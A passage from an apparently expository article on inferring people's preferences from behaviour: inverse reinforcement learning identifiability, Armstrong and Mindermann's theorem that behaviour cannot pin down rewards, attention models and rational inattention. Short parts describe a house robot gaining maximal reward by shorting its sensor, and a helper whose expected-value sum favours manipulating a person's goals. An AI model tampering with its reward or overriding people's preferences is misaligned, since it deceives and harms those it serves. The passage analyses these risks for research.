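New observations can replace some of these assumptions. If the woman's service rate falls to 20% after the upgrade, the choice formula implies that a service has a net cost to her of about $70. Substituting c = 70 into 0.9d − c = 110 gives d = 200, so a worn boiler costs her about $200. If the neighbour's rate stays at 90%, the same calculation shows that he likes the visits.

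Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each environment alone leaves the state values free, but both must yield the same reward for every action in every state. If the transitions differ enough, the only adjustment to the two sets of values that satisfies this is adding a constant, so the reward is identified up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a test that a computer can run. For each action, the test places the matrix I − β₁T₁ for the first environment beside I − β₂T₂ for the second, where I is the identity matrix and each T holds that action's transition probabilities. It then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

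Modest differences between environments can be enough to recover the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents moving around a grid of 100 squares, with 40% random movement in one environment and 20% in the other. The pair passed the test, and the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant.

With real data, the environments also have to differ enough to outweigh estimation error. Suppose that, instead of the full upgrade, the woman gets a boiler that becomes worn 98% of the time without a service. This identifies her reward in theory, but her service rate would drop only from 90.0% to 89.4% while the neighbour's stayed at 90.0%, so it would take many thousands of yearly decisions to tell the two rates apart.

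The method also assumes that the person's rewards stay the same and that she understands the new environment. If nobody tells the woman about the upgrade, she will keep booking services in 90% of years, and the analyst will conclude that she enjoys them. Simulated agents don't have this problem, because the researcher can have each one replan with the correct transitions.

Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can impose any transitions on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. They also study the case in which the observer has to choose from a fixed list of environments, which is more realistic because few people would let a researcher change the consequences of their actions at will.

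Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents, in any number of environments, can't identify the full reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agents' actions. For example, the woman can't make a winter warmer by booking a service, so how much she hates cold winters never influences her choice. This problem is common in economics, where people respond to prices and demand that they don't control. This missing information may not matter for predicting the woman's choices, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much a cold winter hurts her.

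Assumptions about the form of the reward can help identify it. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Without restrictions on the reward, observing the firm in two environments was not enough to identify it. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, and recovered all three weights exactly. The simulated firm's reward did have that form, but an analyst studying a real firm would have to choose the right quantities to include.

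### Agents who look different distances ahead

An analyst can also learn rewards that one person's choices don't reveal by observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors. Suppose the woman's sister has the same costs but counts a dollar next year as 50 cents. For her a service is worth 0.5 × 200 − 70, or $30 more than skipping it, so she books one in 65% of years. The two rates give the equations 0.9d − c = 110 and 0.5d − c = 30, whose only solution is d = 200 and c = 70. Rolland and colleagues give the general condition, which requires the actions to differ enough in what they lead to. The method works only if the sisters have the same rewards and the analyst knows both discount factors.

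A deadline can similarly help the analyst infer a single person's rewards. If the woman is about to move out and the next occupant will pay the fuel bills, a service brings her no future benefit, and her rate in the last year drops to 20%. Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed horizon can make rewards identifiable up to a constant, provided the rewards don't change from year to year and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. The analyst must also know what the final state is worth to her, including anything extra the buyer of her house would pay for a sound boiler.

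When the discount factor is unknown, the ambiguity grows. An owner with a β of 0.5 who loses $360 a year to a worn boiler also has it serviced in 90% of years, because 0.5 × 360 − 70 is again 110. Outside evidence about rewards can resolve this ambiguity. If receipts show that a service costs $70, fuel bills show that wear costs $200, and the woman cares only about money, then 200β − 70 = 110, so β is 0.9. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that certain restrictions on rewards, together with correct beliefs, identify the discount factor.

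Rawat and Rust also credit Yao and colleagues (2024) with showing that an analyst can infer both rewards and discount factors from agents who share the same rewards but have different planning horizons. This requires enough agents. Two would be too few in the ten-state example, because their policies supply 20 numbers and there are 21 unknowns, 19 for the rewards (apart from the constant) and two for the discount factors. The analyst would need a third agent or a third action.

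### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An analyst who can't identify the reward may still be able to answer their question. The table gives the rate at which each boiler owner would book a service after various changes.

| Change | The woman | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A service costs $50 more | 77% | 77% |
| The firm stops servicing worn boilers | Almost 100% while the boiler is sound | Almost 100% while the boiler is sound |
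| An upgrade keeps every boiler sound | 20% | 90% |
| The owner's discount factor falls to 0.5 | 65% | 90% |
| The owner will move out within the year | 20% | 90% |

The first three predictions are the same for both owners, so an analyst can make them without knowing which reward is right. Adding a known amount to the price leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, and the loan still cancels. The same holds when the firm withdraws an option, because the remaining actions lead to the same outcomes as before. The woman now avoids skipping a service because she would have high fuel bills permanently, and the neighbour avoids it because he would lose his visits.

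van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with the original transitions and discount factor, the choice rates determine how an agent would behave with a restricted menu. They also determine how much better one policy is than another for that agent. Shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between two policies stays fixed. Starting with a sound boiler, the woman would lose $700 in today's money by always having it serviced and $1,800 by never doing so. The neighbour would gain $1,100 from always doing it and nothing from never doing it. Always servicing is therefore better than never servicing by $1,100 for both of them. An analyst could get the same figure from the logarithms of the choice rates. But those rates can't show whether the owner gains or loses overall, which matters if the alternative is to live without a boiler.

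In the last three rows, the transitions, the discount factor or the horizon changes, and the two owners no longer make the same choices. Predicting behavior after such changes generally requires further assumptions or observations. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who also find that some important classes of predictions hold for every reward in the family, while others depend heavily on which reward the analyst picks.

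Data from several environments can extend the safe predictions to a new one, even when the reward remains unidentified. Rolland and colleagues show that this works exactly when observing an agent in the new environment would not further narrow the family of rewards that fit the data. They tested the idea on a grid where wind pushes the agent and changes independently of it, so the full reward cannot be identified. Yet after they had observed agents under four wind patterns, any reward that fitted all four also gave the best policy under other patterns. For the simulated firm, observations at two low levels of productivity shocks were enough to predict its investment when the shocks were at least fifteen times as large. The condition for such predictions depends only on transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can check before collecting any choices whether the planned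 observations would support the prediction.

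## When the degree of rationality is unknown

The analysis of the boiler owners assumed that the observer knew their planner. The woman and her neighbour looked ahead correctly and made mistakes at a known rate, so the observer only had to infer the reward. Real people often plan badly, and an observer rarely knows how badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer from behaviour when both the reward and the planner are unknown. They concluded that behaviour then places no limit on what the reward could be, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

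### Planner and reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p, so that p(R) is the policy it produces from the reward function R. The planner p includes a person's skill, biases and forgetfulness, while R captures everything she values. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every state and how each action changes the state, so that any remaining difficulty can't be due to a shortage of data.

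Consider a woman who orders cake when the menu also offers salad. At least four pairs fit her order:

| Planner | Her reward | What a helper acting on that reward would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for cake, 0 for salad | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cake, 0 for salad | Salad |
| Indifferent: orders cake whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either |
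| Weak-willed: counts later effects at half their value | Cake gives 0.4 in pleasure now and costs 0.6 in health later; salad gives 0 | Salad |

For the weak-willed woman, cake is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in total, so salad would be better for her. But at the table she counts only half of the harm to her health, so cake seems worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and she orders it.

Her order gives no reason to favour the greedy and weak-willed accounts over the other two, though most people would take only those two seriously. Seeing more of her behaviour won't help either. If she walks home by a longer route that avoids a bakery, the greedy account can assign a reward of 1 to that route, and an indifferent planner can take it for no reason, even though a friend would conclude that she is fighting temptation.

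### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given.

They also note that, conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. An analyst who knows either the planner or the reward can therefore learn something about the other from the policy, but the policy alone gives no information about either.

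Observing people in a second environment, which helped so much with the boiler owners, no longer helps. The observer could infer from the fall in the woman's service rate after the upgrade that she disliked paying for services, but only by knowing how she planned. Someone who enjoys the engineer's visits but forgets to book them when his boiler gives no trouble could show the same fall. A planner can respond to each new environment in any way, so new environments add behaviour to explain but don't rule out any reward.

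The gap also appears in the formula for weighing rewards by evidence:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

An observer needs P(p), the prior probability of each planner, to work out how well a reward explains the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never establish what ought to be. The comparison is loose because what a person wants may well be a fact about her, but it fits the planner better, since calling an act a mistake judges it against a standard.

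### How much a helper could lose

A helper that can't identify the reward might still find a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* limits this possibility. They studied machines whose reward readings may be wrong. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. Without some assumption about the fault, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the readings for baking cakes are faulty. When the planner is unknown, a person's behaviour can mislead a helper about the reward in much the same way.

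The *regret* of a helper's policy g is the value the person loses because the helper did not follow the best policy for her reward. If V(g, R) is the expected total reward from g, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve, then

Reg(g, R) = V*(R) − V(g, R)

The theorem states that, whatever g the helper follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward:

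1. Find the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Call their values M and m. No regret can exceed M − m.
2. Suppose g earns V under R. Its regret is M − V.
3. Now suppose the true reward is −R. Every value changes sign, so the best policy earns −m and g earns −V. The regret is V − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

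Both R and −R fit the person's behaviour, by the previous theorem, so the helper can't exclude either.

In the dessert example, suppose the preferred dish is worth 1 and the other −1. A helper that always brings cake loses nothing if she wants cake and 2 if she wants salad. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case. Hedging can thus halve the worst-case expected loss compared with committing to one reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, either of which might hold the reward. No policy does better than alternating between them, which forgoes half of the attainable value.

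*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related bound on accuracy. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person but differ in which action she prefers, a procedure that works only from the records has the same chance of naming each action in both worlds. Its chances of naming the two preferred actions add up to at most one, so it errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are. The paper lists ways to avoid this bound: reliable statements from the person, interventions, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible.

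These bounds concern the worst case. A helper that assumes people usually want what they order may do very well on average if that assumption is true.

### Why a more accurate model does not help

Researchers usually choose between models by how well they predict. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argued that this standard fails for inferring preferences. In his "easy" version of the problem, the researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

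Christiano argues that an engineer who wants a machine to perform as well as an expert can have it imitate the expert. Inferring the expert's goals offers something extra only when the machine should do better, and it must then keep some parts of the expert's behaviour and discard others. A model of the expert's mistakes determines which parts to discard, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Accuracy doesn't help in choosing an error model, because every pair in the table perfectly predicts when the woman at the restaurant orders cake.

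Studying the brain as a product of design doesn't obviously supply the missing standard. Christiano suspects that any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which people don't want a helper to pursue for them. He also doubts that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing their behaviour in full.

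He makes an exception for narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the route choices in the Google Maps study also fit. The exception doesn't cover designing a city or running a company, because the consequences spread too widely for people to choose nearly rationally.

Christiano's argument does not depend on a theorem about programs, and it applies to any method that evaluates models by fit alone. The obvious criterion to add to fit is simplicity.

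### Why a simpler explanation does not help

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. General relativity is simpler, but little depends on the choice because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's wants can also predict the same behaviour, yet one leads a helper to bring cake and the other to bring salad.

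Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. Under the matching version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability. Their argument goes as follows:

1. No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy. Given any such pair, a few more lines of code apply p to R and produce π. A very short pair would therefore yield a very short program for π as well.
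2. The indifferent pair is barely longer than the policy. Its planner consists of π and an instruction to ignore the reward, and its reward is zero.
3. The greedy pair is barely longer too. Its reward pays 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else, and its planner only has to find the largest number in a list.
4. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs.

All three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long, and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100. If a sensible account of her weak will and her concern for health needs 1,001,000 bits, the razor favours an account in which she wants nothing.

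Negating both the planner and the reward also produces an explanation that fits the policy. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, which gives p(R), so (−p, −R) fits the policy whenever (p, R) does. The program grows by only two minus signs. In the reversed version of the weak-willed account, cake is unpleasant now but good for the woman's health, for a total of +0.2. She orders the better dish because her planner gets every sign wrong. A helper acting on this account would encourage her to eat more cake.

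Other measures of simplicity can also fail to rule out the degenerate pairs. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that earns a reward. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that its pair stays near the minimum complexity when the measure includes running time. The other two degenerate pairs also stay near the minimum if a planner may inspect the program that computes its reward, because it can then find the policy inside and run it directly.

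Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude both pairs. But an account could still meet this requirement by describing the woman as indifferent in some states and greedy in others, in the right proportion.

Stuart Armstrong had published an informal version of the proof in a post. In his introduction to the post, Rohin Shah cautioned that the argument is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Machine learning researchers usually enforce simplicity through regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. Shah considered the argument suggestive, but not a proof that regularisation fails.

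### What they proved and what they conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language "reasonable" if the conversions above take short programs in it. They prove that in any such language, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs, and reversing both signs changes a pair's complexity very little. They also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and give three arguments for this but no proof.

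The first argument concerns how detailed human biases are. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias, known as anchoring, would have to give its strength for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair therefore has a long description. But so does the policy, since a complete record of what someone would do already includes how her bids respond to an irrelevant number. The pair adds only the judgement that this response is a bias and not a taste.

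Their argument from disagreement is more directly relevant to that addition. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Even people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Any division of behaviour into values and mistakes therefore includes information about the person who made it that isn't in the policy.

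It is hard to say how much information must be added. Choosing one of a thousand overall standards of rationality takes only about ten bits. But if people judge thousands of kinds of choice case by case, with no common rule, specifying their judgments could add thousands of bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple rule that turns behaviour into values, without success. They consider this failure evidence, but not proof, that no such rule exists.

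Armstrong later restated the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates this with an auction of milk and dark chocolate. Suppose a man bids more for the milk chocolate. He may like it better, or a large number he has just seen may have pushed up his bid. The bid is a single fact, but describing both his taste and his bias takes two. Still, the general claim holds only if no short program can compute people's biases from their complete policy, so it restates the conjecture more than it supports it.

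The conjecture could be false. Perhaps the shortest program for human behaviour contains separate parts for values and for planning, because people really work that way. The degenerate pairs would then have sensible pairs hidden inside them. An indifferent planner, for example, would have to store the woman's policy as "apply weak will to a concern for health", even though its pair assigns her no such concern. A reader of Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* used a hockey match to show how separating goals can shorten a description. When the teams change ends, someone who has described their goals separately has only one thing to update. Armstrong replied that people find such divisions easy because they have a theory of mind, a built-in sense of what others think and want. The same division might not be simple for an agent without one.

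Some recent work does without a reward altogether. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people learn to behave rationally as they learn other social norms, by completing patterns they have absorbed from their community. It claims to explain, with fewer assumptions, everything that reward-based theories explain, and argues that Occam's razor therefore favours it. If that is right, a helper trying to infer a person's reward function would be looking for something that the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour leaves out.

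### Choosing the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long one. The code lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large.

A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* raised the related objection that the draft's results depended on a constant with no stated upper limit, while the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. The objection also applies to the published version, where explanations of "comparable" complexity can differ by any amount up to a constant. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a difference of 20 bits makes the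 simpler explanation about a million times more likely. Someone who applied the razor strictly might therefore strongly favour the weak-willed woman over her reversed twin.

But that preference would rest on details that have nothing to do with the woman, such as whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest or the smallest item in a list. A reader of Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* made the point by imagining a chess program rewritten to minimise a negated score, then run on hardware that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round. The same wires would carry the same signals as before. The reader concluded that the difference between a rational program and an anti-rational one may exist only in the description, so the theorem might reflect a defect in the formalism rather than a mystery about people. Armstrong agreed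 that preferences are an interpretation of an agent, but he did not think this helped anyone who must choose an interpretation and act on it.

The sensible account might well be the simplest in a language that has short words for "temptation" and "regret", as ordinary human language arguably does. But anyone who chooses a language for that reason is relying on their own view of human nature.

In a separate comment on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a reader proposed adding two modest assumptions to the razor: that values are simple and that people are quite good at achieving what they value. This would at least exclude the anti-greedy account. Armstrong answered that demanding simple values pushes towards people having no values, and that treating people as noisily rational records their systematic errors as wants. The reader replied that the inferred values would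 be wrong but correlated with the right ones. That may be good enough for a helper choosing desserts, but the proposal still depends on assuming that people are competent, which was not inferred from their behaviour.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether simplicity should guide decisions. It quotes Milton Friedman's remark that the choice among equally supported hypotheses must be partly arbitrary, and notes that he never explained why a scientist must choose just one. A decision-maker can instead keep every explanation that fits the evidence and look for an action that does acceptably well under all of them. If the set includes every reward, the half-regret theorem limits how well any action can do, so the decision-maker has to narrow the set first.

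### How people read one another

People routinely infer what others want, and they often agree. A diner who sees the woman avoid the bakery, order cake anyway and sigh will probably reach the same conclusion as her friends. This appears to refute the theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw the opposite conclusion. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and these beliefs can't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. David Lewis's principle of charity is one example, and a much more modest one is the assumption that a sigh after dessert expresses regret.

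The theorem also applies to what the woman says about herself. Saying "I wish I'd had the salad" is part of her policy, and an indifferent planner can produce that sentence as easily as it produces her order for the cake. Treating such statements as sincere and well informed is again an assumption, though few people would give it up.

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* shows how these assumptions enter ordinary software. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait, which Armstrong defines roughly as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers collect examples, train a neural network, check its results and correct its errors. This resembles teaching a network to recognise dogs, except that inspecting a post can't establish what readers would ultimately want, so the programmers rely on their own sense of it at every stage.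 The method can work because their assumptions resemble their users', but Armstrong expects it to need repairs when the network is applied to unfamiliar material or to users unlike the programmers.

Agreement among observers is weaker support for their assumptions than it looks, because they may share a mistake. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that a helper might infer that a man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, the helper might infer that he really wants heroin, since he would act as if he did after trying it, and that his abstinence is the mistake. Nearly everyone rejects the second inference because they think behaviour under addiction is poor evidence of what someone wants. A helper would need the same belief to reject it.

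Distinguishing persuasion from manipulation requires the same kind of judgement. Suppose an advertisement changes what a man buys. An analyst can describe him as rational throughout, with a reward that includes whatever the advertisement made him pursue, or can hold his reward fixed and say that the advertisement disrupted his planning. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* a person's reward as putting him in a situation where his policy leads to high regret, measured by that reward. The advertisement therefore counts as overriding only under the second description.

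They also show why a helper might use such methods. Suppose it can leave a man alone, for a value of 20, or push him towards a new goal that is easy to satisfy. Pushing him yields only 15 if his reward hasn't changed, but 100 if the new goal is truly his. Even a helper that sees only a 10% chance that the new goal is truly his will push him, because the expected value of pushing is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5, which is more than 20.

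A simple assumption about the planner can be enough to make preferences identifiable. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an agent that first interprets the menu, perhaps wrongly, and then picks its favourite from the options as it understands them. If the interpretation meets only two mild conditions, the agent's choices reveal nothing about its preferences. Adding a further condition identifies them completely, but it is hard to tell whether that condition holds for humans.

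### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the agent's policy is the only evidence. Two agents that behave identically can work differently inside, so evidence about their internal workings could in principle tell them apart.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only two particular cards in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in, and her choice fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose.

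Suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read. In one version, it estimates the chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above 50%. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in if that chance is below 50%. We can tell the two versions apart by reading the code, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning.

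*Learning human preferences* examines that proviso. Armstrong distinguishes black-box access, which reveals what an agent would do in any situation, from white-box access, which also reveals its algorithm. White-box access does not include labels, so an analyst may find three connected modules and still have to decide which one holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions. Armstrong calls access that includes the labels "structured white-box".

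Choosing the simplest labelling of the modules doesn't guarantee a sensible one. The analyst could treat the belief and preference modules as wires that only pass signals along, and assign everything else to the action selector. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it needs no boundaries between modules, and it is nearly the same as the indifferent planner. Even when an algorithm is tiny, knowing all of it may not be enough to infer the agent's preferences. In his earlier post, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. The full algorithm is consistent with the switch representing coercion, release from an obligation or a change of taste.

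Extra assumptions can narrow down the possible labels. For instance, an analyst could assume that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, or that a red face and shouting usually mean anger. These assumptions seem easier to defend than a complete list of human errors, because they concern what "preference" means and how people express feelings. An analyst could also check some of them against one another.

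Assumptions about an agent's internal structure may still fail to identify its preferences. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that preferences might have no module of their own and might instead be something observers compute from many parts of the agent. Armstrong sketches an optimistic case in which a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to sort a brain into plausible modules, and a pessimistic one in which beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples don't separate them. He left open the empirical question of which case holds for human brains.

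## Limited attention and costly information

Economic models of limited attention allow far fewer planners than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows any. In these models, a person has one stable preference and chooses the best option in her consideration set, which contains only the options she notices, so she may miss something she would have liked more. If the model doesn't restrict which options she notices, her choices fit every preference, because she may have noticed only what she chose. To infer her preference, an analyst therefore needs an assumption about how she comes to notice options.

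### Inferring what someone noticed

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change what else she notices. If Γ(S) is the set of options she notices on the menu S, then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

They call a rule with this property an *attention filter*. Many common shortcuts have the property, such as looking only at the first page of search results or comparing only the three cheapest suppliers. A careful decision about which options are worth inspecting also has it, because any shortlist that could be drawn up after an ignored option is removed could also have been drawn up before. The property can fail when the menu itself carries information, as when the diner saw frog's legs on it and concluded that the cook was good.

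Suppose a traveller books a room on four occasions, with different hotels available each time:

| Available | She books |
|---|---|
| x, y and z | x |
| x and y | x |
| y and z | y |
| x and z | z |

These choices violate the weak axiom, because she takes x over z when y is available and z over x when it isn't. With an attention filter, the reversal is informative:

1. Removing y from the full list changed her choice from x to z.
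2. If she hadn't noticed y, removing it would have left her consideration set unchanged, and so her choice too.
3. She therefore noticed y and booked x anyway, so she prefers x to y.

Her ranking of z remains open. She may like z best and x second, and have overlooked z whenever y was available. Or she may like x best and z least, and have overlooked x when only x and z were available. Masatlioglu and colleagues treat a preference as revealed only if it holds in every explanation the model allows. Here, only the preference for x over y does. They prove that linking reversals like this one into chains yields every preference that the choices reveal. If the chains form a cycle, the choices are inconsistent with the model.

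The method can contradict what a person's choices seem to show. In their example, a supermarket sells four products, x, y, z and t, and a customer visits only the first aisle, which holds two of them. The shop puts y and z in that aisle whenever it has them. It never puts x and y in the same aisle, because both come in big boxes, and it puts t in the first aisle only if a space remains. When all four are in stock, the customer sees y and z and takes z. When y sells out, x replaces it and she takes x. When z sells out too, t replaces it and she takes t.

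Her switch when y disappears shows that she prefers z to y, and her switch when z disappears shows that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y. Yet she never takes x while y is in stock, and when the shop has only those two, she takes y. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's interests from their choices without a model of how they choose. By their criterion, y is better for her than x. An analyst can avoid this error only by knowing something about how she shops.

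If removing an unchosen option never changes what a person chooses, her choices reveal no preference under the attention filter model, because she may have compared everything on offer or noticed only the option she chose. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) tries to avoid this problem by assuming that a person always compares at least two options, so every choice from a pair reveals a preference. If her choices from pairs are consistent, they reveal a complete ranking. But the traveller's three choices from pairs form a cycle, so if she has a stable preference, she must have noticed only one hotel in at least one of them.

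### When attention varies from day to day

These inferences assume that a person notices the same options every time she faces the same menu. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) argues that this assumption has limited the use of such models with real data. If the traveller overlooked z on Monday and saw it on Tuesday, removing y did not cause her switch. The paper lets attention vary at random and draws conclusions that hold under many attention rules. In its version of the inference, she prefers x to y if removing y makes her choose x less often.

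Stronger assumptions about attention allow an analyst to learn much more. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, suppose that a person notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the menu, and takes the best of those she notices. Suppose she prefers x to y but notices x only 30% of the time and y 80% of the time. Her choices would be as follows:

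| Available | Takes x | Takes y | Takes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Only x | 30% | – | 70% |
| Only y | – | 80% | 20% |

She takes y when she notices it but not x, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. An analyst who applied the noisy-rationality formula to the first row would conclude that she likes y better. The other rows show that she prefers x. Removing x raises y's share, but removing y leaves x's share unchanged, because she never takes y if she has seen x. Under noisy rationality, removing either option would raise the other's share. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies from enough menus identify both the preference and every attention probability.

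Most of these customers have not seen x, so advertising would help its seller more than a price cut. The seller might cut the price instead if customers disliked x.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. This fails on a web page with room for ten hotels, where removing one brings another into view. The model also describes one person with one preference. If the shares come from many travellers with different tastes, some who would have chosen y will choose x when y is removed, even if everyone notices every option.

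### Paying for information

A person can also know exactly which options she has and not know what they are worth to her. In models of rational inattention, she can find out, but finding out takes effort. She chooses how much to learn, and about what, so as to maximise

expected pay-off − λ × information gathered

where λ is her cost per unit of information. The usual measure of information is the average reduction in her uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy. In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that the best strategy produces a modified logit formula:

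P(j | v) = P⁰(j) exp(v_j / λ) / Σ_k P⁰(k) exp(v_k / λ)

Here v_j is the true pay-off of option j, and the weight P⁰(j) is how likely she expects to be to choose j before she learns anything. Apart from these weights, the formula is the noisy-rationality formula with λ in place of σ. The weights come from the same maximisation, so they depend on her prior beliefs.

For example, suppose a shop sells fragile and sturdy devices that look alike. A warranty is worth $10 more than its price on a fragile device and $10 less on a sturdy one. Shoppers can learn which kind they have by reading reviews, and λ is $10. Three shoppers who differ only in their prior beliefs will behave very differently:

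| Her belief that the device is fragile | Buys if it is fragile | Buys if it is sturdy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 40% | 52% | 13% |
| 25% | Never | Never |

An analyst who used the ordinary formula with σ at $10 would infer from the second shopper's 52% that the warranty on a fragile device is worth only about 70 cents more than its price. The third shopper would gain $10 from that warranty too, but she thinks a fragile device so unlikely that she doesn't read the reviews. Her choices look the same as those of someone who knows all about warranties and dislikes them. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, note that this theory is distinctive in allowing options to have zero probability of being chosen, since most random-utility models give every option some chance. They add that as λ approaches zero, the person chooses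 as if fully informed, and as λ grows without limit, she learns nothing and takes whatever looks best on average.

### Recovering pay-offs, costs and beliefs

Choices can sometimes reveal beliefs here, because beliefs affect choices in a definite way. Suppose an analyst knows the dollar pay-offs and which devices are fragile, and sees the second shopper buy the warranty for 51.8% of fragile devices and 12.7% of sturdy ones.

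1. The log odds of buying, meaning the logarithm of the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying, are 0.07 for fragile devices and −1.93 for sturdy ones. Her weights are the same in both cases, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts. The difference of 2 comes from a $20 change in pay-off, so λ is $10.
2. Putting λ back into the formula gives her weights. Before reading anything, she expected to buy 28.4% of the time.
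3. If p is her belief that a device is fragile, then 51.8p + 12.7(1 − p) = 28.4, so p is 40%.

If half the devices are fragile, the analyst has found a mistaken belief without asking her anything. The analyst could not do this for Ann and Beth using bets, but can do it here because the value of each outcome is already known.

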